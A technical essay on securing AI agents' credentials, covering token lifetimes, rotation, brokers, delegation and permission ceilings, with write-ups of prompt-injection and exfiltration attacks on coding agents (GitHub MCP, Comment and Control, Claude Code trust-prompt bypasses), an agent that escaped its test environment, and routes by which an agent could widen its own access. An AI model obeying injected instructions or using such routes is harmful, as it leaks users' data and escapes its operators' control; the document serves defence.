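Short lifetimes help most when detection is slow. In the Nx theft, almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. If they had been one-hour tokens that the thieves couldn't renew, each would have worked for half an hour on average after the theft. An owner who can revoke a stolen token within two minutes gains almost nothing by cutting the lifetime from an hour to 15 minutes.

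These formulas understate the risk for a system that renews early. If the broker replaces each token halfway through its life, the token in use always has at least half its life left, so a stolen copy of a 60-minute or 15-minute token will still work five minutes later. Malware that stays on the machine can also wait for the next renewal and take a token with nearly its full lifetime left.

An attacker can do serious damage even during a short exposure. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack on a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The main run of deletions included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were lost. At that rate, an attacker would attempt about 36 deletions in two and a half minutes, the average exposure for a five-minute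 token.

### The cost of renewing often

A five-minute token renewed at the halfway point needs a new copy every 150 seconds. For 10,000 agents, the issuer must handle:

10,000 / 150 ≈ 67 requests a second

With one-hour tokens renewed every 30 minutes, a token service for 10,000 agents would handle fewer than six renewals a second. A single well-built service can manage 67 a second, but that rate is harder for a database. If each renewal meant a new database account, 10,000 agents renewing at that rate on one database would require it to create 67 accounts and delete 67 others every second while also answering queries.

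These are averages, and if all the agents start together after a power failure, they will also renew together, sending the issuer 10,000 requests at once every 150 seconds. Adding a random delay to each agent's schedule spreads out the load. Signing is no obstacle when each agent's machine has its own chip, since even the TPM that Sambrook and Sovio timed would be busy for only a third of a second every 150 seconds.

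Issuer outages limit how short a token's lifetime can be more than load on the issuer does. A broker that renews each token halfway through its lifetime has the other half to keep retrying. With one-hour tokens, the issuer can be down for 30 minutes before any agent loses access, but with five-minute tokens it can be down for only two and a half. An operator who wants five-minute tokens therefore needs an issuer that can recover from a failure in about two minutes, which probably means running several copies in different places.

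### The ARTEX case

Attackers now use AI agents to find and use leaked credentials. ARTEX is a tool for testing a network's security by attacking it. An anonymous developer published it as open source on GitHub in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. The developer later closed the source code, but GitHub users had already made more than 12,000 copies.

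Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in to Microsoft's cloud. The attackers' agents then acted inside the victims' systems with those applications' permissions.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes an attack in which an agent searched public GitHub, found an application's secret and logged in as the application. Five minutes after starting the search, it was taking data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, where organisations store other secrets. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version, without a person's help.

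Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), an Argentine news report, cautions that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, an Italian commentary, adds that Microsoft attributed this case to agentic software in general and did not name ARTEX. Other reported attacks were slower. Google's researchers saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a password-guessing campaign that took just under three hours to reach privileged access.

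### Whether rotation helps when abuse takes minutes

One could read the case as evidence that rotation has become pointless, because hardly any organisation replaces a secret within five minutes of losing it. If an organisation changes a secret every 90 days and an attacker steals it at a random moment, the secret has a 99.996% chance of still working five minutes later.

Help Net Security's article on leaked secrets, written from GitGuardian's point of view, reaches the opposite conclusion, that organisations must automate rotation and revocation because a process that waits for a support ticket and a weekly maintenance window will always be too slow. GitGuardian sells tools for this work, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

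The two positions concern different delays. The five minutes began when the agent started searching for a secret that was already public. Rotation can make a secret useless between its publication and an attacker's search, which may come years later. Most of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in 2026, and an agent can find old ones as easily as new ones.

GitGuardian tested this with a version of ARTEX that had no special tool for finding secrets. Its researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some of them in old versions of files and on side branches. In every run where the agent investigated, it began looking for credentials within 13 seconds and found eight of the nine. One of these was an Amazon key that a developer had supposedly deleted in the next commit. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery.

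ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reports that the UK government's Planning Inspectorate left a Microsoft login on public GitHub for 18 months. The login still worked when a researcher tested it, and it gave access to the agency's SharePoint sites and employees' private files. The agency says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report and that nobody had stolen data. A 90-day limit on the login would have ended this access within three months, provided nobody published its replacement too.

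Scheduled rotation is therefore useful for clearing out old secrets, but it offers almost no protection against someone who finds a new one. To guard against that, the organisation needs credentials that last only minutes, or ones that a developer can't publish by accident. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let an application on Azure log in without a secret in its code. Where an application can't use them, Microsoft advises renewing its secrets and limiting their lifetime.

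Faster detection would also help. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says current attack tools "trade stealth for speed" and generate heavy traffic, though it warns that later tools may be quieter, Help Net Security reports. But a login with a valid secret looks like normal application activity and won't trigger alarms for failed logins. The owner would need alarms for unusual behaviour after login, such as an application reading secrets it has never used before.

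In the five-minute case, revoking the application's secret afterwards would not have been enough, because the agent had reached a store of other secrets and any it took would also have needed replacing.

### An intruder who can renew

The arithmetic so far assumes that the intruder has one copied token and can't get another. If the intruder can request new tokens through the same channel as the broker, the lifetime of each token doesn't limit how long the intruder keeps access. METR's intruder was active for about three weeks. Someone who could renew one-hour tokens for that long would collect about 500 of them.

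In the Azure attack that Biometric Update describes, the attacker took over two application identities and used one to explore the victim's cloud for 15 and a half hours. The platform issued at least five tokens to the other, four of which the attacker used for deletions and one to list storage accounts and retrieve their keys. Even if each token had lasted only five minutes, someone with the application's secret could have kept requesting new ones. Locks on some resources and protection against deletion reduced the damage.

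An application's secret had appeared in a public GitHub issue, though Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker used it to get in. Such a secret is a renewal credential, so its lifetime matters more than the lifetime of the tokens obtained with it.

Lynch and Panchal's design has a similar weakness. The token that the agent presents to its tools lasts about 85 minutes in their printed example, and the database accounts are temporary. But to exchange the user's login token for this one, the agent's service must send its own application password, which an intruder inside the service could read. The intruder would still need a valid user token for each exchange, but these pass through the service whenever someone uses it. If the service used federation or a hardware key instead, it would have no application password to copy.

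Dantuluri and Sundi tested this limit. They built a small broker that ties each short-lived token to a SPIFFE-style identity, then attacked it. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design, including an attempt to use an expired token, and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. They expected this result and list it as an assumption of the design.

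A SPIRE helper would have the same problem if malware ran inside the broker's process, because the operating system would identify the caller as the broker. The malware would then get each new certificate as it arrived. The same applies to a Vault login or identity token that the agent can reach.

The renewal channel must therefore stay outside the sandbox, in the broker. If each renewal requires a signature from a hardware key, an intruder can renew tokens only while they have access to the machine. Tokens tied to the key would also be useless elsewhere. If they aren't tied to it, the last bearer token the intruder obtained would still work until it expired, so the exposure after the intruder's removal is at most one lifetime. Someone must still decide whether the agent should keep its access at all, because an automatic timer can't.

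### Tokens that outlive revocation

Revocation does not always take effect at once. Many access tokens contain their permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but the service will accept a revoked token until it expires unless somebody sends the service a list of revoked tokens.

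Amazon's temporary credentials have a similar limitation. An administrator cannot cancel a single set, but can add a rule that blocks every session the token service issued for a given role before a certain time. The rule also cuts off legitimate programs using that role until they obtain new credentials.

The alternative is to check for revocation on every request. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does this in about 2.6 microseconds, because all requests go through it and it keeps its own list of revoked tokens. If the service had to query an issuer over a network, each check would take milliseconds and would fail whenever the issuer was unreachable. Their broker also rejects tokens derived from a revoked one, so revoking an agent's token also ends any access other agents received through it.

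If the agent never holds the real token, an operator can cut off its access faster than the issuer can, by having the injecting proxy stop adding the token to requests. The token may remain valid for another hour, but only someone who already has a copy or can take one from the broker could use it.

### How rotation goes wrong

An intruder who still has access during an emergency rotation can steal the new credentials too. For example, if malware is reading a build server's environment variables and the team puts a new key on that server before removing the malware, the attacker has the new key within seconds. The same happens if the team replaces ten keys over three days and an old key that hasn't been replaced yet gives access to the place where the new ones are stored.

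It is safer to remove the intruder's access first, then revoke the old credentials together, and then issue new ones from a clean machine. Because this causes an interruption, teams are tempted to replace keys one at a time. According to Help Net Security, an agent running ARTEX escaped a researcher's test environment and broke into an internal application at WorkOS, a developer platform. WorkOS then rotated the credentials of connected services and blocked internet access to all its internal tools.

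Teams also often miss a credential, or one of its many copies on the same machine. Copies of a revoked key are not a security risk, but any program still using one will fail, so Help Net Security advises listing the dependent programs before a rotation. It also advises checking the logs afterwards for new keys, accounts and permissions that the intruder may have created, because the intruder could use them to keep access even after the team has replaced every credential on its list.

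Agents that work in parallel can lock each other out. OAuth servers often issue an access token for requests and a longer-lived refresh token for getting the next access token. To detect theft, many servers accept each refresh token only once and send a new one with each renewal.

Suppose a developer runs four coding agents that share a saved login. The first agent uses the refresh token and receives a new one. The second then sends the old token. The issuer can't tell whether the reused token came from a legitimate agent or a thief, so it may cancel the new token too. All four agents then lose access until the developer logs in again. A single agent can also lose access if the reply containing its new refresh token is lost, because it still has only the old one.

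Some issuers avoid this by accepting the old refresh token for a short time after its first use, which gives a thief the same opportunity. It is better to have a single broker renew the login for all the agents. The broker can run one renewal at a time, and no agent needs to hold a refresh token.

Expiry can also cause an outage if renewal fails. The agents keep working until the current credential expires, so a fault in the evening may stop them overnight. The broker should therefore raise an alarm when a renewal is late, while the old credential still works. Falling back to a permanent key would keep the agents running but bring back the secret that rotation was meant to remove.

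Clock errors matter more as lifetimes get shorter. Suppose the issuer creates a five-minute token at 10:00 and the broker replaces it at 10:02:30. A service whose clock is three minutes fast will reject the token from 10:02, so the agent's requests fail for 30 seconds in each cycle. The same error would go unnoticed with one-hour tokens replaced halfway through their lifetime. If the service's clock is three minutes slow, it accepts the token until 10:08, and it may reject a new token at first because the token's start time appears to be in the future. Many services tolerate a few minutes' difference to avoid such failures, but with three minutes of tolerance, a thief could use a five-minute token for up to eight minutes.

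## Keeping issue, scope and revocation out of the agent's hands

Automatic rotation can keep an agent supplied with fresh credentials for years without anyone deciding whether it should still have them. Managing a credential includes making that decision and choosing what the credential permits. If the example agent controlled either, hiding its GitHub token from it would achieve little, because it could issue itself another token or add repositories to the one it had.

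### Who should hold each operation

| Operation | Who should hold it | Evidence the issuer should require |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol: register an agent and its key | The person who answers for the agent | Attestation of the key, and that person's signature on what the agent may do |
| Issue: hand out a working credential | The issuer, at the broker's request | Proof of the enrolled key, and a permission still in force |
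| Renew: replace a credential before it expires | The issuer, at the broker's request | The same proof, made afresh |
| Widen: add a service, an action or a later end date | The owner of the service or data concerned | A new signature, as for enrolment |
| Delegate: give another agent part of the access | The broker, if the first credential allows it | Proof of the first credential, the new agent's key, and a check that nothing has grown |
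| Revoke: end a credential early | The agent's owner, the data's owner or the security team, each acting alone | An ordinary staff login |
| Recover: restore access after losing a key or an issuer | Two people together | Proof of both identities by a route the agent cannot reach |

Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user who gives an agent a task from the operator, the organisation that sets its policy and supplies its credentials. The operator may forbid something that the user requests. Zorz (2026), in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, interviews Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax. Thakker would combine the two limits by giving an agent that works for one person its own identity as well as that person's, so that it can do only what both are allowed to do. An agent that just borrows the person's login can reach everything that person can.

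In Ganesan's enrolment process, the broker creates the agent's key and shows a person a plain-language draft of what the agent may do, on a phone if necessary. The person signs the draft with a passkey. The service stores the agent's key separately from the person's own logins, so revoking one leaves the other working.

Revocation should be easy, because failing to revoke a credential when necessary may lead to theft, whereas a mistaken revocation causes an outage. An agent can safely give up its own access, but it should not be able to revoke anyone else's, because a planted instruction could then stop a whole team's work.

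In Ganesan's design, a failed attestation check or a break in the agent's activity log automatically revokes the agent's credential. If the company's login system revokes the agent, the broker also destroys the agent's keys, so a false alarm means enrolling the agent again. Suspending the credential first and destroying the key only after someone has investigated would avoid this, and would be just as safe if the suspension took effect immediately.

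The design does not describe recovery. Many otherwise strict schemes are lax about it because the person asking for help has lost their usual proof of identity.

### The first secret

A program asking for its first credential has nothing yet to prove its identity with. An operator could give the broker a password for Vault, but that password would be a long-lived secret that needs as much protection as everything it unlocks. CNCF hosts both SPIFFE and SPIRE, and its *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* lists reducing reliance on such starting secrets among the projects' purposes.

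Platform attestation gets the proof from a party that already knows the machine. On a cloud platform, that is the company that started it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the exchange on Amazon's cloud:

1. An operator registers the broker with the SPIRE server in advance. The entry, according to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, contains the identity to issue, the conditions a program must meet and a parent identity, which for a broker would normally be that of the SPIRE helper on its machine.

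2. When the machine starts, the helper obtains a signed document from Amazon that identifies the machine.

3. The helper sends this document to the SPIRE server. It first checks the server's certificate against information that the operator installed, so an impostor cannot pose as the server.

4. The server asks Amazon to confirm the document. It may also look up details such as the machine's tags, which are labels that administrators attach to it.

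5. The server gives the helper an identity of its own, then sends it the entries for programs that may run on that machine.

6. The broker asks the helper for its first certificate, and the usual cycle of renewals begins.

The operator has put no secret on the machine. The information in step 3 is public, but someone who replaced it could direct the helper to a false server.

The agent must not be able to imitate the helper or the broker. By default, any program on an Amazon machine can request that machine's identity document, so the sandbox has to block the address that supplies it. The agent must also be unable to satisfy the entry's conditions by itself. If an entry accepts any machine tagged "broker" and the agent may edit tags, it can make another machine qualify.

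Whoever writes the entries decides which program gets which identity. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* describes a setting that lists the identities with administrator rights over the server. Neither the agent nor its broker should be on that list.

A cloud provider can't prove the identity of a developer's laptop, but the laptop's TPM can. For a machine with neither a cloud provider nor a TPM, the SPIRE server can generate a join token, which is a single-use password. If a thief uses the token first, the real helper will fail to register, which gives the operator a reason to investigate.

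In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat each renewal as another chance to make these checks. At every issue and renewal, the issuer looks at evidence about the agent's software and surroundings. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identity the credential names and how long it lasts. A machine that has changed since enrolment can therefore lose access at the next renewal. The draft leaves the choice of evidence to each organisation. A working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, so the details may change.

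### What a renewal may change

A renewal may give an agent more time but never more scope. Renewals run without a person watching, so if a renewal request could add access to another repository, anyone able to renew could gain that access. OAuth already has this rule for refresh tokens. A program may ask for fewer permissions than the user originally granted, but the issuer must not grant more.

Renewal also needs a time limit. The person who enrols the agent can set a final date, after which renewals fail until somebody signs again.

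A permission can also grow without any change to its name. GitHub's older personal access tokens have a permission called "repo" that covers every repository the user can access, so when the user joins another project, the token covers that project too. The example agent needs one of GitHub's newer tokens, which can be limited to a single repository.

### One delegation

Agents often start other agents to do part of a job, and the second agent's credential should grant a subset of the first one's permissions. Suppose the example agent is fixing a fault in customers' orders and starts a log-reading agent to find the error in the database.

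| | Example agent has | Log-reading agent gets | Issuer would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Push access to acme/shop | Nothing | Read access to acme/billing |
| Database | Read access to error_log and orders | Read access to error_log | Read access to customers |
| End | 18:00 | 14:30 | 20:00 |
| Key storage | TPM or better | TPM or better | A key in a file |

The example agent asks the broker for the second credential and names the limits it wants. The broker creates a separate key for the log-reading agent. The issuer checks that the first credential is still valid, that the request came from the program that credential belongs to, and that none of the requested limits is broader than the first credential's. Vault then creates a Postgres account that can read only error_log, and deletes the account at 14:30. If the developer revokes the example agent's access at 14:10, the issuer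 ends the log-reading agent's access at the same time.

The last row follows Ganesan's rule that a delegated credential cannot allow weaker key protection than the original. He applies the same procedure when a task moves from a laptop to the cloud. The cloud agent gets a new key and a narrower credential, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

Dantuluri and Sundi tried to bypass these checks in their broker by removing a restriction from a token, widening another restriction, requesting extra scope during an exchange and delegating a token that the attacker did not hold. The broker refused every attempt. They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 of them on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one bearer token. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they delegated, so it is weak evidence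 about real workloads. But in real workloads too, a larger environment would not give the sub-agent more actions to abuse.

Most existing standards leave it to whoever runs the issuer to narrow a token's scope. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that OAuth's standard for exchanging one token for another supports narrowing only in part, and that MCP's authorisation rules don't provide it between agents. Macaroons and Biscuit, two token formats made for delegation, build narrowing into the token by letting any holder add restrictions but not remove them.

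Deciding whether one permission is narrower than another can be difficult. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a user who gives a coordinating agent $5,000 to arrange a holiday. The coordinator gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. Before acting, a service can trace the grants back to the user and refuse if any step added authority. Sums of money are easy to compare, but Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the test differs from one field to another, and with databases it can be misleading. A saved query called recent_errors sounds narrower than the error log, but it may also include data from the customer table.

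Separate grants can also add up to more than the original. If the coordinator gave $1,500 to each of four agents, every grant would be smaller than $5,000, but the agents could spend $6,000 together. An issuer can prevent this by subtracting each grant from what remains. Information is harder to count, since two agents might each read a harmless half of a sensitive record. Surapani and colleagues list limiting these combined effects among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

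### Administrators and users of a key

HSMs have long separated the people who administer a device from the programs that use its keys. PKCS#11 defines two roles for this. Only the security officer can set up the device and the user's PIN, and only the user can sign with private keys.

That separation is incomplete for an agent's broker, because the user role can normally create and delete keys as well as sign with them. On many devices, the security officer can also set a new PIN and then log in as the user.

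Some HSMs divide the work further. In Amazon's CloudHSM, administrators manage accounts and crypto users own keys. An owner can share a key with another crypto user, who can then sign with it but not delete it, export it or share it again. An operator can let one account own the example agent's key and give the broker a second account that can only sign with it. An administrator could still reset the owner's password and log in as the owner, so Amazon lets customers require several administrators to approve a reset.

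Amazon's simpler key service also separates key administrators from key users, but administrators can normally edit the policy that lists the users and add themselves to it. The separation therefore protects the key from a broker that can only sign, but not from an administrator.

### Permission boundaries in the cloud

Some programs need to create cloud roles. A deployment program, for instance, may make a new role for each application it installs. Without further limits, it could create a role with every permission and then use that role itself.

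Amazon's answer is a permissions boundary, a ceiling that an administrator attaches to a role:

what the role can do = what its policies grant ∩ what the boundary allows

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in both. If the boundary allows only reading the orders database and writing logs, a program that adds full administrator rights to its own role can still do only those two things. The boundary grants nothing by itself, so the role also needs ordinary permissions.

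The ceiling holds only if the program cannot change or remove it. The administrator must also require every role the program creates to carry the same boundary, which Amazon's rules can enforce. If the program can switch to an existing role that has no boundary, or start a server that runs under such a role, it gets that role's full permissions. Some cloud resources have their own access rules, which in certain cases can grant permissions the boundary leaves out, so explicitly prohibiting anything critical is safer than just omitting it.

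### Indirect routes to management

An agent without any management permission may still be able to change something on which its permissions depend.

The policy file is the most obvious case, because if the broker reads its rules from the repository where the agent works, the agent can edit them in an ordinary commit. In Vault, a token refers to its policies by name, and Vault reads their current text at each request, so anyone who can edit a policy can widen the access of every token that uses it without renewing any of them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism among them assumed an honest policy author.

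An agent can also reach the broker through the pipeline that builds and deploys it. Whoever controls that pipeline can replace the broker with a program that prints its secrets. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers used writable workflow files, which define automated jobs, to keep control of agents they had hijacked. GitHub requires a separate permission to change workflow files, and the example agent doesn't need it. But workflows usually run the project's tests and build scripts, which the agent must edit to do its job. The broker should therefore have its own repository and pipeline that the agent can't write to.

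An agent that can create accounts could also get around these limits by creating an account that has more rights than its own, or one that still works after the owner revokes the agent's credential. Account creation should stay with the issuer, which can record each new account as a child of the agent's credential and delete it when that credential is revoked.

Account recovery messages should go to a mailbox that no agent can open, a precaution that is easy to miss. Many services email a password-reset link to the recovery address whenever anyone asks for one, on the assumption that only the account's owner can read the mailbox. If the example agent reads customers' fault reports from a shared mailbox that is also the recovery address for the company's GitHub account, it can request a link and take over the account.

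An operator can look for such routes by listing the people and programs that can change each permission, and then listing who or what can change the things they rely on. The search ends when every path leads to a person or to a system that the agent cannot write to.

### When a repository's settings overrode the trust prompt

Claude Code can read settings from a file inside a repository, so a team can share one configuration. Anyone who can commit to the repository can edit that file. The first time a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it, and the settings should have no dangerous effect before the user agrees.

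*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at the security firm Check Point found in Claude Code. In the first, commands in the settings ran as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, even though the prompt had suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything. In the second, the settings approved the project's own MCP servers in advance, so the commands that start those servers ran before the user could answer the prompt. The third let the settings redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent the first requests, including the user's API key, before the user had answered. With that key, an attacker could read and change files that the user's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

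Anthropic fixed the flaws between August and December 2025. Rashidi independently confirmed two of them in the US government's vulnerability database.

A similar flaw followed in March 2026. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, Claude Code read the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. So a repository could select the mode that bypasses permission checks, and the user would never see the prompt. CISA recorded no known exploitation at the time, and version 2.1.53 fixed the flaw.

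In three of these cases, the repository's settings took effect before anyone had decided to trust it. Correcting the order helps, but security still depends heavily on one answer. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* covers research by the firm Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four start helper programs named in a project's configuration after a single prompt that usually defaults to yes.

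The rule for delegation would work better here. A repository's settings could add to the restrictions set by the user or company, but never relax them. This would be less convenient for teams, since each developer would have to approve shared tools from outside the repository. A broker outside the sandbox adds a second layer of protection, because a malicious setting might still run a command, but the command would have no API key to send away.

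### Credentials that nobody enrolled

These controls apply only to credentials the issuer knows about. A developer may enrol the example agent properly but forget about an old cloud key in their home directory. If the sandbox can read that directory, the agent can also use this unmanaged key to reach the cloud. The sandbox should therefore start with an empty home directory.

Agents can also open their own accounts. An agent that needs a web service for testing might register with an email address, choose a password and save it in a file. The operator's issuer did not create this account and cannot revoke it. If the agent uploads customer data there, ending its GitHub and database access will not retrieve the data. The issuer also cannot revoke an SSH key that an agent generates and adds to a server itself, as METR's intruder did.

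An operator can restrict the sandbox to named services and give the agent no mailbox for confirming registrations. When a task needs a new account, the broker can open it and store the password. The operator can also compare the accounts and keys at each approved service before and after a task to see what the agent has added there, but this won't reveal additions at services that aren't checked.

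### An agent that administers infrastructure

An agent that runs a company's servers is hard to restrict because its job may include changing permissions. An agent that manages the secret store is even harder to restrict, because anyone who can edit the store's policies can give themselves access to every secret in it.

An agent can do some of this work without such power. Vault, for example, can replace its own database administrator password with one that it never displays. An agent that is allowed to start that operation, but not to read secrets or edit policies, can rotate the password without learning it. The operator can let the agent start other routine tasks in the same way.

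For the rest, operators can separate proposing a change from applying it. In Zorz's interview, Thakker lets an infrastructure agent propose a change and run the plan, which previews what the change would do. Applying it requires a separate permission, and the change goes through the same review and pipeline as an engineer's. With Terraform, a common tool for this work, the preview can run code from the proposed change and read stored records that contain passwords, so it should run outside the agent's sandbox, under an account that cannot alter anything.

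A stricter arrangement requires a person to approve each action. The approval must cover that exact action, or the agent could change its proposal after the person approves it. A repair with six sequential steps takes an hour longer if each step waits ten minutes for approval. People also approve requests carelessly when they receive them often.

With a separate issuer, the agent can administer the company's main cloud account freely, but its own credentials come from a second account that has different administrators and that the agent cannot change. The operator can then always end the agent's access, whatever the agent has done to the main account. This adds almost no delay to each change, but the company must run a second system.

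| Arrangement | Delay | Risk of lock-out | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, pipeline applies | One review per change | Low, since engineers can apply changes too | Hide a harmful line in a large change |
| Person approves each action | One wait per action | The agent stops when no approver is available | Get approval from someone who isn't reading closely |
| Separate issuer | Almost none | The agent stops if the issuer fails | Damage anything it administers, until someone revokes its access |

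A sensible default combines these arrangements by sending ordinary changes through the pipeline, requiring personal approval for any change to permissions, and leaving the agent's own credentials to a separate issuer. The agent must not also hold an engineer's login, or it could review its own proposals under the engineer's name.

Lock-out becomes a serious risk when the systems depend on each other. If the agent needs a credential from Vault to repair Vault, neither the agent nor an engineer who logs in the same way can fix an outage. The company needs an emergency credential that works without Vault, and giving it to one person would create an administrator with no check on them. Splitting it among several people helps, but the number required matters. Suppose each person is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others:

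| People needed | Chance that enough are reachable |
|---|---|
| One named person | 90% |
| Both of two | 81% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% |

Vault's default is the last of these. After a restart, it requires three of five key shares before releasing any secrets, unless the operator has set up automatic unlocking. Real teams do somewhat worse than the table shows, because people in one office tend to be asleep or on holiday at the same time. Any use of the emergency credential should also set off an alarm, since it bypasses every other restriction on the agent and its operators.

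## What an agent can still do with access it cannot steal

Even if the example agent can neither read its credentials nor change what they permit, it can still push code to GitHub and query the database, because its job requires both. GitHub checks that the credential sent with each request is genuine, is currently valid and permits the action. A request that a stranger persuaded the agent to make passes these checks, just as one the developer wanted does.

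An agent can also misuse its access without an attacker's involvement. If it misreads an error log and pushes a change that removes a necessary price check, the request still carries a valid credential. Brokers, hardware keys and short lifetimes control who can hold or copy a credential, but they can't distinguish good uses from bad ones.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

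The company's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. The programmers added a way to choose, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, with each new permission opening holes in programs that had been secure and each new restriction breaking legitimate ones.

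Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not use the name to access the file.

Like the compiler, the example agent has access from its operator and takes text from strangers. Someone who files a bug report can't read the orders table, but the agent can, and text in the report may lead it to do so. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on outside content with the user's authority.

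Capabilities help less with a language model than with a compiler. Once the compiler has a separate reference for each file, its code uses the right one every time. A model receives the developer's request and the bug report as text in the same context and can't reliably distinguish them, so it may use the wrong reference. If it legitimately holds references to both the orders table and a public repository, it can copy data from the table to the repository.

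### One token for public and private repositories

The GitHub attack of 2025, in which a malicious bug report led an agent to publish private data, was a demonstration by two researchers, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how they connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using a test account with several private repositories and a public one that contained a simple game. They filed the malicious report in the public repository, then, acting as the user, asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports there.

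The agent read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request revealed the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

A hardware key or a five-minute token lifetime would have made no difference, because the agent sent every request itself, from the right machine and while the token was valid. The weakness was the token's scope, which covered both repositories that strangers could write to and repositories they were not supposed to see. Invariant Labs notes that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch.

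In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post about the case, Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The example agent has all three if its repository is public, even though each of its tokens is narrow, because it can read customers' orders, takes bug reports from strangers, and can push data where anyone can see it.

### Agents in build pipelines

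Many projects run an agent automatically when someone comments on an issue or opens a pull request. In 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on an attack he named Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through text that any outsider could post. The agents leaked credentials, which the attacker could collect on GitHub. The attack required no action from the victim except with Copilot, where someone had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent.

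All three companies confirmed the findings. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions, Anthropic blocked one command, and GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix did not change its agent's tools and that Anthropic's agent still had more tools than a security review needs.

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Guan co-wrote, measured how common the problem is. The team's program, JAW, first determines whether an outsider's text can reach the agent in a workflow and what the agent's tools can do. It then writes an attack, runs it and revises it after each failure. The team ran the workflows in private copies of the repositories with made-up secrets.

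JAW hijacked 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows, about 3.7%. The sample seems to have included workflows with no agent, so the share is probably higher among workflows that do have one. In the cases the paper lists, the hijack usually leaked a credential.

Restrictions on the agent's commands did not reliably stop attacks. A closer test covered nine combinations of workflow and model, with models released in 2025. Two earlier attack methods failed against every workflow with strong restrictions on commands, while JAW succeeded against all nine combinations after an average of 2.3 to 6 attempts. In Google's workflow, for example, the agent could run only a short list of commands, but those commands could still access the secret.

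A broker outside the agent's environment would help more here than in the other two cases, provided it covered every credential. *GitInject* (2026), a study of similar attacks, describes a setting that keeps GitHub's token out of the clone's configuration file. This stops an attack that reads the file but doesn't protect credentials stored elsewhere.

A hijacked agent also keeps its tools. On another automation platform, n8n, JAW took over a workflow that lets people ask a database questions in a chat window, and got it to run an attacker's database commands. Hiding the database password would not have prevented this.

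### Files sent out under the attacker's key

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent for office work that reads and edits files on the user's computer. Its code runs in a virtual machine that, by default, can reach only sites on an approved list. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list is meant to stop injected instructions from sending the user's data out. The list includes Anthropic's own API.

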